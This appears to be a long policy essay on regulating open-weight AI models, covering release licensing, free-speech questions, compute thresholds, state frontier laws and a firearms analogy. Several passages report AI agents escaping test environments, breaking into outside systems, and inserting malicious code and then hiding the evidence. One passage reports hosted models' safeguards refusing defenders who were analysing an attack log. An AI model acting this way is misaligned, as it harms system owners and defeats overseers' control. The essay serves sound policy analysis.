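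A power to block a model is much less useful for open weights than for a hosted model, because the government has to use it before the weights are published. MONITOR's approval requirement would let it do so. Evaluators inside a company could hear about a planned release early, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and open models currently catch up with closed ones in much less time. Under any of the bills, Congress could require developers to give notice a fixed number of days before they publish weights. This requirement would be easy to follow, and a breach would be obvious.

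### Developers outside the country

An American licensing requirement wouldn't bind a company in Beijing. The day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The ChinaTechNews commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that an American ban on Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage, while everyone else, including attackers, could still use the models.

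This is a strong objection to a rule that only one country adopts. If the best open models are Chinese, a licence for American releases would stop few releases that add to the danger, since a better model would already be available. The rule would matter more if an American company planned to release a model well ahead of every existing open one.

Foreign developers still answer to their own governments. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. China gains a lot from open release, including goodwill abroad and attention for its startups, which lack the chips to serve many users themselves. But in July, President Xi Jinping called for security and control as well as openness, and Webster thinks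 a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could lead Beijing to restrict releases.

Very few companies can train a model near the frontier, and most of them are in the United States or China. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of the releases that matter. Both would have some self-interest in agreeing, because an attacker can use an open model against targets in either country. Neither government has yet shown that it would give up the advantages of open release.

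### Are weights speech?

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require people to get official permission before they speak.

The closest precedents are lawsuits over the export licences that the US government required for encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled in his favour, holding that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the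 court reached a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges must consider what the code does and national security.

Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but nobody learns much by reading a model's billions of weights. In that respect, weights are less like speech than source code is. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues on this basis that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. The Bernstein court left open how the law should treat compiled code, which normally only machines read.

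An essay in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights may have some First Amendment protection but denies that this makes safety laws unconstitutional in general. Courts have faced similar arguments about computer files for printing guns.

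Even if weights are not speech, a licensing law could face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building speech protections into any licensing law. That seems sensible, because the protections would improve the law even if weights are not speech. The faults in the licensing rules in Bernstein's case suggest including written standards for refusal, a short deadline, and quick review by a judge. A law limited to a few models with measured dangerous abilities would also be easier to defend than one that covered every release.

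### Research, competition and defence

Restricting open weights has drawbacks even where it works. Among the benefits of open weights, Tse and colleagues list private use on local machines, fine-tuning for languages that large companies neglect, and research that needs direct access to the weights, such as studying how a model works inside. According to another essay in Just Security, export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world.

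Controls on releasing weights would also hurt defenders. In July, Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2, which it hosted on its own servers, so an order like the one against Mythos 5 could not have cut off its access.

Controls limited to models near the frontier would preserve most of these benefits. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if capabilities grew. The hacking results of 2026 are a good reason to repeat that assessment, especially for models well ahead of any that people can already download. Blocking a model when an equally dangerous one is already public would prevent little harm and lose the blocked model's benefits.

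If a regulator compares each new model only with the last one, it can approve a long series of small increases in risk. For example, if each release raises some measure of risk by 5%, and the regulator allows increases of up to 5%, the risk will be about 63% higher after ten releases, although no single release broke the limit. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend periodically checking the cumulative trend. A regulator could also compare each model with a baseline, such as the open models available when the law took effect, and change that baseline only when defences have improved.

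## Controls on training

A government can intervene while a developer is still training a model, before controls on release start to matter. At that stage, the government has few companies to watch.

### Why large training runs are easy to find

A company can't easily hide a large training run, because it would have to hide the chips. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 8,000 chip-years, or about 32,000 chips working for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. That many chips fill a data centre and use as much electricity as a town, so suppliers, builders and power companies know about them.

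Few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, counts only a handful of such models, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Developers that rent chips also leave records with the cloud company. Ansari explains that customer checks are easier for training than for everyday use, because a training customer commits to a long job on many chips, whereas requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software.

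Outsiders can therefore learn that a large run is under way, but not what data the developer is using or how well it protects the weights, so rules on data and security need inspectors or honest reports from the developer.

### Measuring a training run

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty begins. The usual estimate for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

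For each token (a word or piece of a word), the training program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only those.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

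6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than two-fifths of California's 10²⁶. The table adds three invented examples.

| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
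| Invented model for a gaming card | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Fine-tuning that smaller model | 30 billion | 10 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | No | No |

A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can work out then whether a law will apply. Nobody can test what a model can do until it is at least partly trained.

### What three states require

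California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI and describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law can apply from the first day of a training run. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning.

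Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have most of the duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and limit catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. Staff who report serious dangers get legal protection against retaliation.

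New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026, and its law is the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table draws on the texts of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

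| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
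| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of these laws requires a license to train a model. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs to develop a frontier model in either state. But the statement mainly lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer doesn't need approval for the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is under 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to have to file.

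The Illinois audit is stricter. The auditor must see unredacted documents, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive the same fee whatever the result. However, the audit checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

All three laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other incidents count if they cause harm on the catastrophic scale described earlier, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare might therefore not have qualified. A developer whose weights were stolen might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when copies could already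 be widespread. Legislators could fix this by making the theft itself reportable.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the laws' main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model without facing those penalties.

### Proposals to restrict training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. But he wants the law to slow development when safety work falls behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, lists the main measures, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

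- Developers would assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally.
- The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

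The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same article reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

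In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days in total, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legally required wait would reduce this competitive disadvantage because it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

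A waiting period would be much harder to enforce than a limit on the size of training runs. A regulator could detect a new run from the chips and electricity it uses, but only someone inside the company could tell which model had helped to design it. Anthropic's own waiting period exempts safety and security research, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Enforcement would therefore depend on the embedded evaluators.

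Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit some AI training. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Such penalties could deter executives, because the authorities know who they are and where to find them.

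The definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already qualify, and a developer can't be sure before training what the finished model will be able to do. A compute threshold would give developers clearer notice, but it would ban every model above it, whatever the model's abilities.

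### Getting the same ability with less training

Compute thresholds lose accuracy as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the computation needed for an ability halves every eight months, roughly the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss new models with that ability while covering more and more large models that were no longer unusual.

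Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. Ansari cites researchers who identify several ways to do this, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and using more computation when the model runs. A program can do the last of these by running a model many times on the same question and picking the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra computation at run time. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one includes run-time computation.

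Distillation causes a similar problem. The hypothetical gaming-card model in the table stays far below both thresholds, even if its developer trained it on answers from a model above them. It would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold. Compute thresholds are therefore most likely to miss the models that people can most easily run at home.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models. A threshold then identifies the models to test, and the tests measure how dangerous they are. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so rules on the stronger model can delay the copies. Extra computation at run time costs money for every task, which limits how many people can use it, though a state's hackers could afford it. These replies support a threshold as a first filter, if somebody keeps it up to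 date.

California has partly prepared for this. From 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law. But lowering the threshold brings in more developers, which gradually removes the advantage of having only a few to watch.

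### Training abroad

State laws can claim authority over foreign developers. Crowell & Moring read them as covering any frontier developer whose models users in the three states can access. But a Chinese company with no American staff or assets could ignore a fine, and state inspectors could not visit its data centre.

The US government has more influence over the chips. Both Amodei and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban support export controls, which can restrict training by companies that American law can't otherwise reach. But smuggling and rented servers in third countries weaken the controls, and a chip shortage may only slow a developer. With 8,000 of the chips in the earlier example instead of 32,000, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a year. That delay could help defenders, and the controls also limit how many models a company can train at once.

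### Acting before anyone is harmed

Howard's objection that a model hurts nobody until someone uses it applies most strongly to training. A ban at this stage gives up all of a model's benefits when officials know least about its dangers. But some precautions have to start during training. A company can't protect weights that thieves have already copied, and the escape from OpenAI's test environment showed that a model can cause harm before release.

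A duty to secure the weights, keep records and notify a regulator is much less burdensome than a ban and doesn't require officials to predict what a model will do. Stopping a training run requires stronger evidence, such as tests of a partly trained model that show a dangerous ability its developer can't contain.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law can avoid some problems with thresholds by regulating the developer as a whole, an approach supported by the Carnegie Endowment proposal mentioned earlier. The duties could begin when a company spends more than a set amount a year on developing advanced AI. They would apply to all the company's models and cover how it secures weights, uses models internally, tests them and reports incidents.

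Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year and trains six models with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. All six would fall below California's threshold, but a spending threshold of $1 billion would cover the company. It would also cover the company's small distilled models and any unreleased prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Auditors already check companies' spending, so a regulator could verify it more easily than a count of operations.

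A spending threshold would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. It could also cover a large company whose AI work posed little risk, unless the law defined the relevant spending carefully. The state laws already use computation to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. A legislature could keep the compute threshold alongside a spending threshold and cover any company that met either one, including a small company training a very large model.

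### The person in case C

Training rules can affect the person in case C only through the model that person downloads. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, delay a model it can't make safe, or protect its weights well enough that nobody steals and publishes them. Each step could keep a dangerous ability off private machines for a while.

Once the person has the weights, training rules have almost no effect. Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 55 million times less computation than California's threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that work would also cover students and hobbyists.

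## The firearms analogy and the arguments drawn from it

Opponents of rules on open models often compare AI with guns, as do some supporters. They draw at least four arguments from the comparison, each of which depends on different facts about guns.

### How American law regulates guns

Federal law regulates guns before anyone fires them, by covering their manufacture, transfer and possession, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Firearms Laws* explains. A company needs a licence to make guns for sale and must put a serial number on each one. Licensed dealers must start a background check on ordinary customers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Gun Policy* counts more than 330 million of these checks from December 1998 to the end of 2019, or about 43,000 a day.

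| Stage | Rule for guns | Nearest rule for open-weight models in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Making it | Federal licence | No licence; some states register large developers from 2027 |
| Marking it | Serial number | None that a user can't remove |
| Handing it over | Background check by licensed dealers | Usually no check on who downloads |
| Having it | Ban for most people with felony convictions; registration of machine guns | None |
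| Misusing it | Criminal law | The same criminal law |

The system has large gaps. Federal law doesn't require a background check when one private person sells a gun to another, and Congress has forbidden a federal gun registry. To trace a gun through a dealer that has closed, officials search images of old sales records by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements*.

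Even so, gun law is not a precedent for regulating use alone. Someone who wants to regulate AI that way needs a different comparison, such as Perault's hammer, which anyone can make, sell or own. Whether a model is more like a hammer or a gun depends on what it can do, so the answer may differ between models.

### People do the harm, so punish use

"Guns don't kill people, people do" has an AI version. Spelled out, it has three premises:

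1. A tool does nothing until a person uses it.
2. Whoever uses it to do harm is responsible for the harm.
3. Punishing that person protects everyone else well enough.

The usual slogan leaves out the third premise, which is often false for guns. More than 45,000 Americans die of gun injuries each year, and just over half of those deaths are suicides, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). The threat of prison can't deter someone who intends to die, and an attacker who intends to die could do far more damage with a capable model than with a gun.

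AI agents raise doubts about the first premise too. In a 2023 essay for a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". The incidents of 2026 make "controlled" hard to defend. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists several besides the intrusions by OpenAI's agents. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then tried to hide the evidence when someone noticed. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's internal systems. The open model Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's computers.

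People set up all of these tests, so it still makes sense to hold somebody responsible. But that would be a careless developer or tester, so a rule that punishes only malicious users would miss these cases.

### Only outlaws will have AI

Gun owners have long warned that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies this to AI: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The argument is that criminals will get a banned model anyway while law-abiding people give theirs up, so a ban would weaken victims without weakening attackers. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

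Criminals get many of their guns from legal owners, which weakens the argument that they will get guns whatever the law says. In New South Wales, Australia, the state government estimates that a legally owned gun is stolen every day, according to The Point's *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback* (2026). The national estimate is one every four hours, or about 2,200 a year. Reducing the number of legal guns therefore leaves fewer for thieves to take. The attackers who struck a Hanukkah celebration at Sydney's Bondi Beach in December 2025 used legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*, so the argument is also wrong to assume that criminals and legal owners are always different people.

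The slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" fits published weights better than it fits guns. A criminal doesn't have to steal a copy from a legal owner, and removing a thousand legal copies would not reduce the supply. If the US banned a model that was already public, companies like Airbnb would delete it, but the ban would not stop hackers like Kimsuky from keeping it.

The slogan is a strong argument against banning possession of published models but a much weaker one against controlling release, unless a foreign developer is about to publish an equally good model. Criminal gangs can't train a frontier model the way people can make a gun at home, so if every developer capable of building one keeps the weights private, outlaws have to steal them or go without.

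Astral Codex Ten's essay doesn't endorse the slogan. It predicts that open weights will prove unsustainable but advises against fighting for a ban now, because governments will act after the first limited disaster. It argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and ban everything. The essay concedes that there might be no small disaster before a large one, because attacks are rare and AI improves quickly.

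Another problem with waiting is that a government could not recall an open model after an attack. When Australia changed its gun laws after a massacre, it could also collect the guns. A ban on open models could stop later releases, but the model used in the attack would remain on private drives.

### Restrictions can work even though people evade them

MacCarthy uses the firearms comparison against opponents of restrictions. He argues that governments have banned guns "to the great improvement of public safety" even though people evade the laws. People would also evade a ban on models that had failed a safety assessment, but most of them would need a download site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, and both are subject to American law. He concludes that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and that ordinary companies would not seek them out there.

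His argument holds only if gun restrictions reduce harm and do so in a way that could also work for model weights.

The best summary of the American evidence is *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by the research organisation RAND. RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition in January. It covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. It finds stronger evidence than before that permit-to-purchase laws, which require a permit to buy a gun, may reduce homicides. Earlier editions found evidence that background checks and waiting periods may reduce gun violence, according to The Trace (2024). The evidence on many other laws is inconclusive. RAND's researchers attribute this to a lack of good studies and warn against treating it as proof that those laws fail.

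Gun-rights advocates dispute the review. Williams (2026), in *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, objects that RAND gets funding for the project from Arnold Ventures, the foundation of a couple he calls anti-gun billionaires. RAND discloses this funding. The objection is a fair reason to check which studies RAND counted and how it graded them, but it doesn't show that any result is wrong.

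The United States has between 265 million and 393 million privately owned guns. If permit laws work there, they probably do so by screening buyers and making them wait rather than by making guns scarce.

### Australia's buyback

In 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania, Australia's governments tried to reduce the number of guns. They agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, with a few exemptions. Owners who handed in banned guns received the market price. Buyers of other guns needed a licence, a "genuine reason" to own a gun, and a separate permit for each purchase, with a 28-day wait.

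Ramchand and Saunders (2021) report in *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away*, an essay for RAND, that the government had bought 659,940 guns by August 2001, about a fifth of the country's total. The share of households with a gun fell from 15.3% around the time of the reform to 8.7% in 1999–2003.

Researchers still argue about how many lives this saved. Gun deaths were already falling before 1996, and the new rules applied everywhere in Australia, so no region stayed under the old rules for comparison. Researchers have tried several ways round this:

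- Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, used the trend before 1996 to forecast deaths after it, then compared the forecast with the real figures.
- Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, searched a long series of yearly figures for abrupt changes, without assuming when one had occurred.
- Leigh and Neill, in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared states where people handed in many guns with states where they handed in few.
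- Bartos and colleagues, whose 2020 study *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reviews, combined figures from 28 other countries into an artificial Australia that had never changed its laws.

| Study | Suicide | Homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and McPhedran | 1.22 gun suicides per 100,000 people, against a forecast of 1.85 | No significant change in gun homicides |
| Lee and Suardi | Little evidence of an effect on gun suicides | Little evidence of an effect on gun homicides |
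| Leigh and Neill | Gun suicides down by almost 80% | Less precise result for gun homicides |
| Bartos and colleagues | No significant effect on all suicides | All homicides about 25% lower than expected |

The evidence on gun suicide is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Ramchand and Saunders report a 95% confidence interval from Leigh and Neill that runs from a fall of about a third to a fall of more than 100%, which is impossible. Several studies also found that suicides by other methods declined after the reform, perhaps because of a national programme to prevent youth suicide. Another team applied one of the before-and-after methods to data from before 1996 and found "significant" effects in several years between 1991 and 1994, when there was no such reform.

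The homicide result from Bartos and colleagues is hard to attribute to the buyback, because the largest gap between the real and the artificial Australia opened in 2002, about when Australia agreed on new handgun controls.

Mass shootings changed most visibly. Between 1979 and the reform, Australia had 13 that killed at least five victims, and it had none from then until at least May 2016. New Zealand had no comparable ban in 1996, but its mass shootings also stopped for about two decades after early 1997. Ramchand and Saunders don't think this refutes the Australian result, since New Zealand had tightened its own gun law in 1992.

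MacCarthy's first claim is therefore plausible, though "great improvement" is stronger than the studies justify. He is right that a gun law doesn't need perfect enforcement to be useful. Australia's 1996 agreement promised a national firearms register, and The Australia Institute's *Australian gun control* (2025) found that the register still did not exist 29 years later.

### Would the same mechanisms work for weights?

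| How a gun law may reduce harm | Guns | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A buyback removes guns that are costly to replace | Anyone with a copy can replace the deleted ones for almost nothing |
| Recovery | Police can seize a gun and destroy it | Police can delete only the copies they find |
| Screening | A dealer can refuse a buyer | A host or cloud company can refuse a customer, but few sites check who downloads |
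| Delay | A buyer has to wait for a permit | Finding a hidden copy takes some time and skill |
| Limits on ammunition | A shooter needs a new cartridge for every shot | A user needs computing power for every answer |

The Australian buyback relied on making guns scarcer, but published weights aren't scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. Australia bought back a fifth of its guns. If a government persuaded people to delete a fifth of all copies of a model's weights, the remaining copies could supply as many people as before.

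Recovery has the same weakness. *Successful Public Policy* (2019) reports that Australians surrendered, or police seized, at least a million guns between 1996 and 2015, about a third of the estimated national total. The authorities melted them down, but people later bought others, and Australia now has more guns than before the 1996 massacre. The state can collect guns again, however. New South Wales began a new buyback on 2 November 2026, paying up to A$1,000 for each gun above a new limit of four per owner, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). A buyback of model weights would be pointless because the seller could keep a copy.

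Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, similarly notes that guns can be tracked and licences revoked, whereas nobody can retract a released model. Lee proposes "fingerprints" that would trace a large model to its developer. These would be less useful than a gun's serial number, because the police usually know who developed a model and need to know who ran it.

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to ammunition. Under the 1996 agreement, Australian dealers could sell ammunition only for guns the buyer was licensed to own, and only in limited quantities. Running a very large model also requires a continuing supply of computing power, which companies sell, and a cloud company can cut off a customer who attacks people. But a chip lasts for years and runs any model, while a cartridge works once and fits only certain guns. A chip seller therefore can't tell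 which model the buyer will run, and a small model needs only a gaming card.

Delay is probably part of the reason gun laws reduce suicide, because a suicidal crisis can pass before the person finds another method. Delay might also prevent some impulsive misuse of AI, such as making sexual images of a classmate. It would do little against a group that spends months planning an attack.

The number of people each attacker can harm matters too. A gunman can be in only one place, so a law that disarms most potential attackers prevents most of the deaths they would have caused. But the few attackers who evade a ban on AI models could still do a lot of damage, because someone running AI agents can attack many targets at once. The spying campaign that CrowdStrike linked to China used AI agents against more than 200 organisations.

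A broad ban on open models would also prevent more legitimate uses than a gun ban. Australia could ask gun owners for a genuine reason because guns have only a few legitimate uses, such as farming, hunting and target shooting. A general-purpose model has thousands, and many of its users couldn't list theirs in advance. MacCarthy accepts this. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" and would ban only those that fail an assessment.

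His case is strongest if the assessment comes before publication, when the model is still scarce and officials know who has it. After publication, a ban would work mainly against businesses and casual users, because they depend on the sites and cloud services he mentions.

MacCarthy also compares a ban on models with laws against images of child sexual abuse. This may be a better comparison than guns because the images are files too. Governments are right to ban these images, even though they can't recall them either. Each person who views or shares an image adds to the harm, so removing most copies does a lot of good. A model that could help kill thousands of people is different, because one remaining copy might be enough to cause that harm.

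He thinks the real gap is companies and users abroad, and proposes working with China to close it. American and Chinese police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He also suggests that developers be required to meet American safety rules before selling in the United States. That could influence a company such as Moonshot, which charges for access to its models as well as publishing their weights, but it would have less effect on a developer that earned nothing from Americans.

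### Wide ownership as protection

Some gun owners value guns as a defence against criminals and a check on the state. Dean applies the same reasoning to AI in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a 2023 essay for the conservative magazine American Thinker. He writes that nuclear war destroys both sides, so the world is safer if only a few rational actors have nuclear weapons. He considers guns different because an armed person can stop a mass shooter, and he argues that guns lead to tyranny if only the state has them and to plunder if only criminals do. Dean compares AI to a lawyer, who puts a defendant on a more equal footing with the prosecutor, and thinks open models similarly let ordinary people keep up with large companies.

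Open Source Defense's newsletter *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* argues that Americans should think about creating, selling, buying and possessing AI in the same way as the right to keep and bear arms, which the Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

The argument has three premises:

1. A state or company that alone controls powerful AI can dominate everyone else.
2. People with their own AI can defend themselves against that power and against criminals.
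3. This protection is worth more than the harm done by the additional people who get AI.

Some evidence on guns counts against the third premise. According to We Are The Mighty, RAND's latest review links stand-your-ground laws, which give people more legal protection if they use lethal force in public, to higher homicide rates. These laws concern the right to use a gun rather than the number of owners, so the finding is only indirect evidence about wide ownership. It also suggests that rules on use matter, as Perault would expect.

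The best evidence for defensive use of open models is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in, after hosted models had refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its engineers had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Because the log contained real attack commands, the safeguards on the hosted models, which Fortune identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, could not distinguish the investigators from an attacker.

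Using GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, the engineers reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, and none of the passwords in the log left the company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American company's models carried out the attack and a Chinese model helped with the defence.

This is a real benefit of open weights, but it doesn't closely resemble an armed citizen stopping a gunman. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work out what the attackers had done, and removed them by closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing passwords. The company says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

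A defender who uses AI to find a software flaw can help protect everyone who installs the maker's fix, including people who have never used AI, whereas a person with a gun can protect only those nearby. But defenders and software makers have to find and fix the flaw before attackers exploit it, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

Biological attacks are much harder to defend against in this way, since a model on a home computer can't stop an infection. In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, Wroe (2026) criticises Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for arguing that a "balance of power" makes AI safe while exempting biological threats. Wroe also doubts that the balance would be stable for other threats. Cold War strategists struggled to keep the peace between two main nuclear powers, and wide access to advanced AI would involve 8.3 billion people.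 Even if defenders eventually gained the advantage, he writes, a very destructive period might come first.

Open weights are also only a partial check on concentrated power. A citizen's rifle may be about as good as a police officer's, but a citizen with one graphics card can't match a company that runs thousands of copies of the same model. As Astral Codex Ten's essay notes, people with the weights can use the model but can't improve it as a frontier company could, so they depend on a few developers for the next one.

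Still, open weights give users some independence, since an order like the one against Mythos 5 can't cut off their access. Wroe replies that the alternative to unrestricted access is regulation by elected governments, not control by one or two companies. That is a fair answer to Dean, but it is less reassuring to anyone who worries about how an elected government will use its power. A rule that covered only new models with measured dangerous abilities would let people keep the models they already have, though defenders might wait longer for a better one.

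## Home-made and 3D-printed guns as a closer comparison

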